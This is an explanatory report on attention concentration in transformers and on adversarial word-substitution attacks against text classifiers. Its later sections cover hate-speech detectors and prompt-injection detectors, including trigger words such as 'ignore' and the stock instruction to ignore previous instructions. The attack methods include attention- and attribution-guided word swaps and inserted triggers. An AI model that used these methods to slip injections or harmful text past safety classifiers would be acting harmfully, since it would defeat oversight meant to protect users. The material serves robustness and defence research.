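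To look for the same difference in large models, Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter text-generating models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, with matching settings and training compute. They ran both models on 1,000 text samples of up to 256 tokens and calculated the share of each head's attention that went to its top token, dividing by the total because sigmoid weights don't sum to 1. Attention was significantly more concentrated in the softmax model, which supports the theory's prediction about concentration at a realistic scale. The result isn't evidence about robustness, because nobody attacked either model in this comparison and neither was a classifier.

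A task can also force a softmax model to concentrate its attention, however the model is trained. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) studied a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token (an ordinary input signal, not a backdoor) and zero at every other position. To output zero, the model has to send its attention somewhere harmless, as in the no-op explanation of BERT's attention to SEP. Ran-Milo proved that any one-layer softmax model with an error close to zero must put almost all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. A ReLU model can solve the task perfectly without giving the first token any attention at those positions.

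The two explanations fit different tasks, and both may apply within one classifier. In Ran-Milo's task, the model needs a sink to get the answer right, and the sink is a fixed first token that an attacker typically can't edit. In the value-softmax model, attention can concentrate on any token, including a word that an attacker can replace, even though the task doesn't require it.

### Flipping a label by swapping one word

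Varre and colleagues tested what this means for an attacker by training small classifiers on an artificial language. They divided the vocabulary into four groups, one for each label, and built every text from words in a single group. Each text was like a list of ten fruits, ten tools, ten birds or ten rivers, and the classifier had to name the category. Any single word reveals the label, so a classifier can get every text right whether it spreads its attention evenly or puts it all on one word. The models trained on 10,000 texts and were tested on 1,000. They ignored word order because it carried no information.

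The attack swapped words between two texts with different labels, choosing the word in each that received the most attention from CLS, excluding CLS itself. The test was whether each text then got the other's label. A list of nine fruits and one hammer counted as a success if the classifier called it a list of tools, though a person would probably still call it a list of fruits.

With one layer and one softmax head, the predictions were easy to flip. Words in such a model can affect the label only through that head's attention, so there is little doubt that the label flipped because it depended almost entirely on one word and that word changed. The same thing happens in the four-word example, except that here training produced the skew instead of hand-picked scores.

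However, the test combines skew on clean inputs with attention capture, and the reported flip rate doesn't separate the two. In a one-layer model that ignores word order, CLS has the same query in every text, so each word always has the same attention score. The replacement word had the highest score in its own text, so it is likely to attract a lot of attention in the new one. In the four-word example, the swap failed when the replacement word had a low score, so an attacker needs a high-scoring replacement as well as a skewed text.

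Also, every training text in the artificial language was pure, so relying on one word never caused an error. Real film reviews mix praise and complaints, so a classifier that relies on one word will often be wrong. Training on real reviews should therefore lead the classifier to use more of the text, although the theory doesn't predict how much more.

Single-word vulnerability doesn't require softmax, either. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) proves that changing one token can hijack the predictions of a single-layer linear transformer, which has no softmax. These models estimate a numerical rule from examples in their input, which is quite different from filtering spam. But a model can depend too heavily on one token without the competition that drives the value-softmax model, so replacing softmax would not by itself remove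 the risk.

### Why more heads can protect a classifier

Varre and colleagues repeated the attack on classifiers with one, two and four heads and with one and two layers. The flip rate fell as they added heads or layers. It fell with more heads even though they report the rate for whichever head gave the attacker the best results, which gave the attacker more chances in models with more heads.

Their explanation is that each head's attention remained concentrated, but different heads focused on different words. Suppose four heads read a list of ten fruits. Each gives 0.9 of its attention to one word, divides the rest evenly among the other nine, and counts equally toward the label. If all four heads focus on the same word, that word has a combined weight of 0.9, and replacing it with a tool flips the label. If each head focuses on a different word, each of those four words has a combined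 weight of about 0.23. Assuming that the new words attract as much attention as the old ones, replacing one or two of the four with tools does not flip the label, but replacing three gives the tools a combined weight of 0.70 and flips it.

Every head in this example has the same entropy and the same largest weight in both cases. Averaging either measure over heads would therefore give the two classifiers identical scores, even though flipping the label takes one swap in one classifier and three in the other. The classifier that takes three swaps has redundancy across its heads. If an attacker replaces the word that one head relies on, other heads still have evidence for the correct label. A single head can also provide redundancy by spreading its attention evenly. If it gave all ten words equal weight, the attacker would have to replace six to flip the label.

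The experiment allowed only one swap per text, so it doesn't show how well a four-head classifier would resist an attacker who could replace one word for each head. Common word-substitution attacks can change several words, and against these attacks redundancy raises the number of edits needed but may not prevent success.

A second layer can provide redundancy in another way. The first layer has already mixed information between positions, so replacing a word removes only part of the evidence at its position. The mixing could also help the attacker, since the new word can influence the positions around it.

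Adding more heads doesn't guarantee that they will attend to different words. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, start from the observation that heads specialise in stages during training while many of them continue to learn similar things. They call such heads "redundant", but these duplicates don't protect a classifier, because one word swap misleads all of them. Varre and colleagues also saw duplication in a different task, where the model had to recall which token had followed another earlier in the text. When they graded the model only on its final prediction, most heads were duplicates of one another.

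BERT's 144 heads therefore don't settle the matter. Most of BeamAttack's successes against BERT still required changing only one word. The same was true of its successes against an older type of network, so concentrated attention alone can't explain them.

One can estimate redundancy by averaging the heads' weights on each word and then taking the largest average. In the example, this gives 0.9 when the heads agree and 0.23 when they don't. Averaging hides a single skewed head, so this estimate should accompany the figures for individual heads, not replace them. It also treats all heads as equally important. In a trained classifier, one head may influence the label much more than the rest, and a word that only this head attends to could still be enough to flip the label.

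## Whether attention weights show what a prediction depends on

Inferring vulnerability from skewed attention assumes that the most attended words decide the label. If they don't, a spammer who could read a filter's attention weights would gain little from them. Researchers have argued about this assumption since 2019. The dispute began with recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text word by word and updates a running memory. These networks had a single attention step near the end, so there was only one row of weights to interpret.

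### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained attention-based networks to classify film reviews, news articles and hospital notes, and to answer questions. Their main model was a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The attention step averages these vectors, and the average determines the label.

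They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much a tiny change to the word would change the output if the attention weights stayed fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in output when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on just over two thirds of the pairs, compared with half by chance. When the task was to distinguish hockey posts from baseball posts, τ with gradients was only about 0.1.

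For a simpler network that computes each word's vector from that word alone, τ with gradients on IMDB was about 0.65. Some of this agreement is expected because, with fixed attention, the gradient for a word in this network is its attention weight times a factor that depends on the word. But τ with leave-one-out scores was also higher than for the recurrent network, by about 0.375 on average across the datasets. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent step explains the weaker agreement in the recurrent network. That step lets every vector include information from the whole text, so a large weight on a position is not simply a weight on the word there.

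Kendall's τ compares every pair of words, including filler words whose order hardly matters, while an attacker cares only about the few top-ranked words. Jain and Wallace concede that agreement might be stronger among those. They doubt that filler words explain the whole result, because gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

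In a second set of experiments, they changed the attention weights of trained models but not the words. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They then searched, for each text, for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the new ones on "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. Such alternatives were slightly harder to find when one word had most of the weight, but the trend was weak. Heavily skewed attention therefore did not guarantee that the prediction depended on those particular weights.

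Hospital notes about diabetes were an exception. When a note led the model to predict diabetes, moving the attention to other words did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such notes are very reliable signs of the condition.

The four-word review shows why the shuffling result is weaker evidence about attacks than it seems. In "funny, tender, clever, gripping", every word has evidence of +1, so the output is 1 whatever the weights are. Deleting "gripping" doesn't change the output either, because the other three words are also positive and then share all the attention. But replacing "gripping" with "slow" flips the label, because that position has 81% of the weight. Shuffling the weights and deleting words would both make this classifier look as if it didn't depend on its most attended word, even though an attacker could fool it by replacing that word.

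### A useful guide, but not the only one

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. They argued that a model learns to compute its weights together with everything else, so weights that a researcher picks separately for each text don't come from any model. Such weights are also easy to find, because an average IMDB review in this dataset has 179 tokens, all feeding into a single number. A prediction can also have more than one adequate explanation, so a second doesn't make the first false.

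In their own tests, they trained a BiLSTM with equal attention weights on every word to see whether the model needed attention at all. They also trained a simple network that processes each word separately, using attention weights from various sources to guide it. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help a different network. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

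| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
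| Simple network, an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

With equal attention weights, the BiLSTM did only slightly worse on SST, a set of short film review sentences, and the drop was even smaller on two news datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter then dropped the news datasets because we can't learn much about attention from a model that doesn't need it. On all four remaining datasets, the simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself. Trained attention therefore tends to favour informative words.

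The adversary in the last row is a second BiLSTM, which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to reproduce the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. On IMDB it reached an F1 of 0.905, matching the original, though the average distance between the two models' attention weights was 0.62 out of a maximum of 0.69. Whole models can thus make nearly the same predictions with very different attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants one true explanation from the weights. But the adversary's weights were poor guides on three of the datasets, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than equal weights.

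An attacker could reasonably use the original BiLSTM's attention weights to choose which words to try changing first. The weights are less useful for comparing how vulnerable two classifiers are. If the adversary model also matched the original's predictions on altered reviews, the two would be equally easy to fool despite their different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't attack either model, so this remains an open question.

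In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested this more directly by erasing attended items from the model's computation and checking whether its decision changed. They reached much the same conclusion as Jain and Wallace. Erasing is closer to an attack than shuffling is, but it still only removes evidence and adds none against the label.

Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed that attention can also conceal what a model uses. They trained models to rely on certain words while giving them very little attention. In the four-word example, the contribution of "slow" is its weight times its value, 0.81 × −1. A weight of 0.01 and a value of −81 would give the same contribution, but an attention map would show almost nothing at that word. Ordinary training doesn't include an objective to hide words, but the result means that a low weight doesn't rule out that a prediction depends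 on the word.

### What carries over to transformers

Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter, and Serrano and Smith didn't test any transformers, but Pruthi and colleagues included BERT in their experiments. How much of the dispute applies to a BERT spam filter depends on why attention failed as an explanation.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the cause was the mixing of words within the model, which also happens in transformer layers. BERT also has many heads, and a word can be prominent in one head but absent from the head that the prediction depends on. Abnar and Zuidema found a weak correlation between last-layer attention and gradients in DistilBERT, which also suggests that attention weights don't reliably show what a prediction depends on.

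The results for equal weights don't carry over to BERT so easily. A BiLSTM can combine words through its memory, so it loses little accuracy when its attention weights are made equal. BERT has no such memory, so fixing all its attention weights would remove its only way of choosing what to combine. We can't infer from an experiment on BiLSTMs how much accuracy BERT would lose.

Later studies have reached different conclusions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviews several of them, including one which argues that the answer depends heavily on the task. Another found that attention in transformers follows the grammatical structure of sentences, which makes it suitable for explaining how a model works in general. This does not show that attention can identify which word led a model to classify a particular message as spam.

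Attention may also be unnecessary for this purpose. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, cites Bastings and Filippova, who wondered why researchers worry about attention when other methods already measure how much each input matters. TextFooler, for example, finds influential words by deleting them. The main advantage of attention is that it takes less computation, since a single run of the model yields all the weights, while deletion takes one run per word.

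### Self-attention attribution

Attention weights become more informative when combined with a measure of how much the prediction responds to them. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, do this for BERT by gradually turning up the attention in a layer from nothing to full strength. For head h with attention weights A_h, the attribution is

Attr_h(A) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

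where A contains the weights of all heads in the layer, F is the model's output for a label, and ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. At α = 0, no token in the layer attends to any other, and at α = 1 the attention is back to normal. The integral averages the gradient over all the steps in between. In practice, Hao and colleagues use 20 steps, which takes about a second for a 128-token text.

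Averaging the gradients matters because a confident model can be insensitive to small changes. Suppose the probability of "spam" rises to 99% by the time attention reaches half strength and then stays there. The gradient at full strength is almost zero, which would make attention look irrelevant, but the average over all the steps includes the rise.

In the four-word example, the output is a weighted sum, so the gradient for each weight is the word's value and the attribution is weight times value. "Gripping" gets +0.81 and "slow" gets −0.81. Norm-weighted attention misses this difference in sign. A separator with a value of zero gets zero attribution, however much attention it receives. However, at the method's intermediate steps each row of weights adds up to α instead of 1, which softmax could never produce, so the attributions partly reflect how the model behaves in states that no real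 input can produce.

Hao and colleagues show one BERT head in which SEP had large attention weights but small attributions. The model had classified two sentences as contradictory, and the largest attributions linked "don't" in the first sentence to "I know" in the second. Attributions also help identify which heads matter. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the two heads with the highest attributions from every layer, but the model still performed well when they kept only those two. Removing heads by average attention weight had a smaller effect. That comparison is hard to interpret, though, because each row of attention weights sums to 1, so the plain average over a head's whole table is the same for every head.

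The experiment most relevant to an attacker reused these high-attribution patterns as triggers. Hao and colleagues took 3,000 inputs, extracted the token pairs with the largest attributions, and inserted those tokens into other texts at the same relative positions. Each trigger had fewer than five tokens. For sentiment, they excluded words on a list of obviously emotional ones, such as "disgust". The attack is white-box because finding a trigger requires gradients, but the attacker can then insert that trigger into any text.

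On SST-2, the strongest trigger against positive sentences linked CLS to the word "nowhere". Accuracy on these sentences fell from 92.8% to 55.0%. Assuming that the trigger corrected no earlier errors, it made BERT misclassify about 41% of the sentences it had originally classified correctly. Negative sentences were harder to attack, and the strongest trigger reduced accuracy on them from 91.8% to 72.2%.

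The most dramatic result was on MNLI, where the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence cut accuracy from 82.9% to 0.8% on pairs where it had originally followed from the first. This probably exaggerates BERT's weakness, because the accuracy figures always count the original label as correct. If the first sentence doesn't mention maths, the second may no longer follow from it once "math" is added, so a classifier that changes its answer could be right. The same doubt applies to some of the sentiment triggers, such as "offers little", which would also make a review sound less favourable to a person.

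Even so, the experiment is better evidence of vulnerability than an attention map, because the patterns changed predictions on other inputs. It supports a version of the premise that uses attribution instead of attention weight. Hao and colleagues didn't compare their triggers with ones chosen by raw attention or at random, so it's unclear how much attribution improved the attack.

### SLALOM: separate scores for value and importance

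Most explanation methods give each word a single score, and people usually read these scores as if they added up to the prediction. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can't work that way, except in trivial cases. The proof starts with a text that repeats one word. In an additive model, "perfect perfect" must score twice as high as "perfect". A transformer's attention takes an average, and the average of two identical vectors is the same vector, so the score doesn't change.

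The proof leaves out position information, which a model could in principle use to determine the length of the text. Leemann and colleagues therefore also tested standard models that include it. They scored each text by its log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative", so zero means that the two labels are equally likely. A four-layer BERT scored both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5, "worst" at −2.6, and "worst perfect" at 0.0.

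They propose an approximation called SLALOM that gives each word t two scores, a value v(t) and an importance s(t). The log odds for a whole text are

F = Σ_i w_i v(t_i), with w_i = exp(s(t_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(t_j))

A word's value is the output it would produce on its own, and its importance determines how much it counts alongside other words. In one film review, for example, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word could outweigh it.

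The four-word example has this form, with the attention scores as importances and the evidence as values. SLALOM, however, gets its scores from the classifier's outputs, without using its attention weights. The faster version runs the classifier on random two-word texts and adjusts the scores until the formula reproduces the outputs. A black-box attacker who can see the classifier's confidence scores could do the same.

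A second version, which fits the scores to copies of a text with a few words removed, is more accurate for that text. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten words and predicted how the output would change, this version's error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's. This suggests that a softmax-weighted average is a decent local description of how these classifiers combine words, and to that extent the four-word example is more realistic than it looks. But it doesn't show that the formula's weights match those in any particular attention head.

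With two scores, an attacker can work out which words to add. A new word with importance s and value v adds exp(s) to the denominator and exp(s)·v to the numerator. The original four-word review has exponentials that sum to 24.80 and an output of +1. Adding a word with an importance of 3 and a value of −2 gives

(24.80 − 2 × 20.09) / (24.80 + 20.09) = −0.34

and the label flips. If the new word had the same value but an importance of 0, the output would be (24.80 − 2) / 25.80 = +0.88. The attack needs a word that is both strongly negative and important. In a longer review, the original words have a larger total, so the attacker may need several such words.

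Leemann and colleagues tried this on a BERT classifier trained on IMDB reviews. They computed the scores for about 1,200 tokens from 15 test reviews and kept the tokens with an importance above 2. More of these had negative values than positive ones. Some of the strongly negative words, such as "somehow", "probably", "maybe", "however" and "surprised", would not strike a reader as criticism. With four small edits, such as adding some of these words, they changed the classifier's prediction for a review from positive to negative while keeping the review's meaning essentially the same.

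The case study covers one review, edited by hand, so it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. It also doesn't show that SLALOM found better words than a simpler search would have. Still, it supports the idea of a vulnerable word more directly than attention weights do, because the scores were used to predict which harmless-looking words would mislead the classifier, and those words were then tested on it.

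SLALOM's biggest limitation is that it gives a word the same scores in every context. If "not" and "bad" both have negative values, every weighted average of them is negative, so the formula can't represent a classifier that correctly treats "not bad" as praise. A word that looks dangerous in two-word tests may be harmless in a particular phrase, or vice versa.

### Unstable explanations and unstable predictions

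An attention map may also change a lot when the input changes very little. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, May 2026) connects this instability to the lowest entropy that an attention layer can reach on any input. The lower this minimum, the further an attacker could in principle move the layer's attention weights.

The proof compares the sets of attention maps a layer can produce under different minimum entropies. A minimum above zero rules out very concentrated maps. Raising it can only remove maps from the set, so the greatest distance between two permitted maps can't increase. When the minimum reaches the entropy of an even split, only the even split is permitted, so the attention can't change.

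The table illustrates the size of the effect with a row of four weights. It gives the Euclidean distance between the original row and the same row with its largest and smallest weights swapped.

| Weights in the row | Entropy in nats | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.81, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.67 | 1.09 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |

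The result limits how far attention can move but doesn't guarantee that a small change to an image will move it that far. It also concerns the lowest entropy a layer can reach, which may be much lower than its entropy on a clean image. A layer could spread its attention evenly over every normal photograph and still concentrate it on one patch when an attacker provides the right pixels. The minimum is therefore more closely related to attention capture than to skew on clean inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite an earlier bound showing that the minimum can fall roughly exponentially as the query and key matrices grow.

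They tested Vision Transformers by searching for small changes to an image that altered its attention map as much as possible. Their sensitivity score compares the direction of the two maps, treated as long vectors, so it ignores overall brightness. It is 0 if the direction stays the same and can't exceed 2. These are the results for a standard-sized model trained with four different methods on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes:

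| Training method | Sensitivity, last-layer attention | Sensitivity, attention rollout | Average entropy (maximum 5.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.12 | 5.26 |
| Adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.27 |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 0.23 | 0.30 | 5.02 |
| High learning rate | 0.14 | 0.35 | 5.03 |

The two methods that lowered entropy made rollout maps much less stable, as the theory would suggest, but made gradient-based explanations more stable. However, this evidence covers only a narrow range of entropy. Even the lowest average in the table is 95% of the maximum, and attention in these models was far less skewed than what Clark and colleagues found in BERT.

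The results on CIFAR10, a set of tiny images, were less clear. The ordinary model had an average entropy of 4.1588 nats, almost exactly the maximum for 64 patches, yet its last-layer map had a sensitivity of 0.91. A model trained with another method had almost the same entropy but a sensitivity of 0.00. If these entropies describe clean images, as they appear to, then almost perfectly even attention did not prevent a large shift. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which depends on the lowest entropy the layer can reach, but it does mean that average entropy on clean images is a poor substitute for that minimum.

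None of these figures is an attack success rate. An explanation is fragile if a small change to the input alters the attention map, and a prediction is fragile if a small change alters the label. In the four-word review, moving the weight of 0.81 from "gripping" to "funny" changes the map but leaves the output at 1, whereas replacing "gripping" with "slow" changes the output but leaves the map as it was.

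Mehrpanah and colleagues try to separate fragile explanations from fragile predictions by subtracting a penalty from the attacker's score when the model's output changes, but the penalty is very small. If the probability of the correct class fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its logarithm would change by 2.2, and with their penalty factor of 0.0001, the attacker's score would fall by only about 0.0002 for that class. The search could therefore easily flip the label. To separate the two, one would have to report how often the label changed as well as how far the map moved, or accept only altered images that kept their original label. Attackers who deliberately distort attention maps mainly threaten people and detectors that rely on those maps.

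Stable explanations aren't a sign of a good classifier either. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that raising the softmax temperature, which means dividing all attention scores by a larger number, makes attention maps steadier by pushing them towards an even split, but an even split explains nothing. They also report an extreme case in ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention. Smoothing one of the network's functions after training reduced the sensitivity of its gradient-based explanations from 0.61 to 0.00, the best result of any method they tried, but also reduced accuracy from 77% to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes.

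## Words that text classifiers over-rely on, and attacks aimed at them

A classifier learns which words to rely on from its training data, where a word often predicts a label more reliably than it does elsewhere. Suppose that 96 of the 100 training tweets containing the word "shut" are hateful. A classifier that labels every tweet containing "shut" as hateful gets 96 of them right. Learning how the surrounding words change the meaning would barely improve its accuracy on these tweets, so it may also flag "the shop is shut today". Anyone who wants to exploit or fix this weakness first has to find the word, and examining attention is one of several ways to do that.

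### Hate-speech detectors and identity terms

Researchers often collect hate speech by searching for keywords, which makes those words look more hateful in the data than they usually are. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, name this as one cause of false alarms. For example, a detector may label "As a Muslim woman, I agree" as hate because it names two social groups. They reported how closely the topics in three collections of tweets matched the keywords used to gather them. All three scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.7 indicates high selection bias.

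Their remedy, entropy-based attention regularisation (EAR), rewards a classifier during training for spreading its attention. In each layer, it averages the attention tables of all heads, applies a second softmax to every row and computes the row's entropy. H^ℓ is the mean of these entropies over all tokens in layer ℓ, including CLS and SEP. The training loss becomes

L = L_C − α Σ_ℓ H^ℓ

where L_C is the usual classification loss and α sets the strength of the reward. The reasoning is that a word which attends mostly to itself keeps nearly the same vector in every sentence, so the classifier reacts to it in the same way whatever surrounds it. A word that draws on its neighbours can mean different things in different places.

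This entropy measures how widely a word's attention is spread, not how much attention the word receives. "Girl" could attend evenly to the whole sentence and still receive 80% of the attention from CLS. The CLS row counts towards the reward, but it is only one of 30 rows in a 30-token tweet.

The second softmax also makes the measure very insensitive to how concentrated the attention is. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so after exponentiation the largest can be at most 2.7 times the smallest. The weights of the four-word review, 0.04, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.81, become 0.19, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.41, and the entropy rises from 0.67 to 1.32 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39. In a 128-token text, even a row with all its weight on one token would have 99.8% of the maximum entropy. Training can still respond to such small differences if α is large enough.

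EAR averages heads before it computes entropy, so it rewards a layer whether each head spreads its attention or the heads concentrate on different words. Either pattern would give a classifier the kind of redundancy that protected the small multi-head models of Varre and colleagues.

Attanasio and colleagues tested bias with sentences built from templates such as "I love all ___" and "I hate all ___", filled with different identity terms. Half of the sentences for each term were hateful. The main score is the AUC, computed for each term and then averaged. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random hateful sentence a higher hate score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The table also shows weighted F1, which averages the two labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is.

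| Tweets used for training | Model | AUC on templates | Weighted F1 on templates | Weighted F1 on real tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | BERT | 71.0 | 58.2 | 69.6 |
| | BERT with EAR | 80.1 | 62.6 | 70.9 |
| Misogyny, Italian | BERT | 47.3 | 39.7 | 81.6 |
| | BERT with EAR | 48.6 | 40.6 | 83.3 |
| Several kinds of hate, English | BERT | 69.4 | 50.2 | 64.7 |
| | BERT with EAR | 74.3 | 40.1 | 83.1 |

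The English misogyny result is the most convincing, since every score improved. An earlier method that reduces the influence of listed identity terms came close to EAR on AUC, at 78.1%. When its list lacked "woman" and "women", its AUC fell to 68.6%, below plain BERT's. EAR needs no list, which is an advantage because nobody can name every over-used word beforehand.

The other two results are weaker. In Italian, both models were slightly worse than guessing on the templates. On the third collection, EAR improved the ranking of the sentences but lowered weighted F1 by ten points. A classifier that labeled every template hateful would score 33.3 on weighted F1 and 66.7 on F1 for the hateful label. BERT with EAR scored 40.1 and 67.5, so it must have labeled nearly all of them hateful. This may be because 88% of the training tweets were hateful.

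None of these tests involved an attacker. The templates resemble word-substitution attacks, because replacing one identity term with another should not change the label, but the researchers chose the replacements in advance and averaged the results. An attacker searches for a single replacement that changes the label. Even if a detector treats all the identity terms alike, some other word could still flip its label.

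Attanasio and colleagues also used entropy to look for such words. They ran an ordinary fine-tuned BERT on its own training tweets, averaged each word's attention entropy and listed the words with the lowest averages. Besides slurs, the lists included "girls", "shut", "stupid", "trying" and "okay". Most were uncommon, appearing in 4.7% of tweets on average, but several appeared almost exclusively in tweets labeled hateful (96% for "shut"). This suggests that low entropy reflects learned associations. They didn't replace the listed words to see whether the predictions changed, so the words are best treated as candidates for testing.

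### Injection detectors and trigger words

A prompt injection is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The classic example is an instruction to ignore all previous ones. Small classifiers often screen incoming text for these attacks. They have the same weakness as hate-speech detectors, since words like "ignore" are common in both attacks and harmless questions.

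Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject test set in *InjecGuard* to measure these false alarms. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked out words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words, leaving 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. The table gives the share of texts that each detector labelled correctly.

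| Detector | Harmless, with trigger words | Other harmless texts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu compare the first column with random guessing at 50%, but every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. LlamaGuard3 scores close to that, but it misses most attacks. PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops flag around two thirds or more of ordinary harmless texts, so trigger words explain only part of their very low scores on NotInject. ProtectAIv2 shows the clearest reliance on particular words. It correctly classifies 86% of ordinary harmless texts but only 57% of those with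 trigger words.

Li and Liu illustrate this result by showing where two classifiers place their attention in the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" ProtectAIv2 concentrates its attention on "ignore" and raises a false alarm, while InjecGuard spreads its attention and classifies the question correctly. The example is suggestive, but it covers only one sentence, and Li and Liu don't report a measure of concentration for the other 338.

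Li and Liu found the problem words in InjecGuard itself without using attention. After a first round of training, they fed the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged had acquired a bias. This test is close to SLALOM's value score. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the biased tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the classifier from scratch with these texts added. Accuracy on NotInject rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and attack detection rose slightly, from 76.0% to 77.4%. An existing method for discouraging such shortcuts improved NotInject accuracy almost as much but cut attack detection to 65.5%.

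A smaller comparison in the same study shows that a little data can create a bias. Before the repair, Li and Liu had added 435 generated samples to a training set of about 77,000 texts. The samples were in formats that were rare in the training data, such as emails and spreadsheets. Attack detection improved from 70.2% to 76.0%, but accuracy on NotInject fell from 75.2% to 64.3%.

The gain from the repair may be somewhat inflated, because Li and Liu used the same model and instructions to write both the 1,000 training texts and the test sentences. The classifier could have learned to recognise the style of these texts as well as to discount the trigger words. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented the work again as *PIGuard*.

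Newer models do much better on the same sentences. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the safety model Granite flagged 1.8% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% (12 out of 113) of those with three. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the former and 2.7% of the latter, and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none of either. These are general safety models, so their low rates may be partly because they don't screen for injections. A detector that relies on particular words might also miss attacks that don't contain them, but NotInject measures only false alarms.

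### Does attention find the words that flip the label?

Researchers can test attention as a guide for attacks by using it to choose which word to change, then comparing the results with those of other selection methods at the same number of edits. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues did this with one edit per text in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (2019). They attacked BERT and an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network used in the early attention debates, on Yelp reviews and the sentence-pair task MultiNLI (MNLI). For each task, they used 100 texts that all the models had classified correctly.

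The attention attack averages attention across the 12 heads in BERT's first layer, selects the word with the most attention, and tries random replacements from the vocabulary until the label changes. A second version does the same with the word that gets the least attention. The leave-one-out attack selects the word whose removal changes the output most and tries replacements for it.

| How the attack chooses its word | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, BERT | MultiNLI, LSTM | MultiNLI, BERT |
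|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random replacement | 1.1% | 0.8% | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| Least attended word | 16% | 11% | 57% | 53% |
| Most attended word | 62% | 17% | 78% | 54% |
| Leave-one-out | 79% | 52% | 95% | 75% |

The first row makes attention look much better than it is, because that row averages the results of single tries, while the other attacks can search the whole vocabulary at their chosen position. A fair random baseline would pick a word at random and then search just as thoroughly. Hsieh and colleagues didn't run one, so the nearest substitute is the attack on the least attended word.

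Compared with that baseline, attention is a good guide for choosing which word to attack in the LSTM, but a poor one for BERT. Choosing the most attended word instead of the least attended one raises the success rate on Yelp by 46 points for the LSTM but only 6 for BERT. On MultiNLI, BERT's difference is 1 point. Both BERT differences could easily be due to chance, since they amount to only six and one texts out of 100. Leave-one-out flipped BERT's label on 52 Yelp reviews, so in at least 35 of them the attention attack chose the wrong word when another would have flipped the label.

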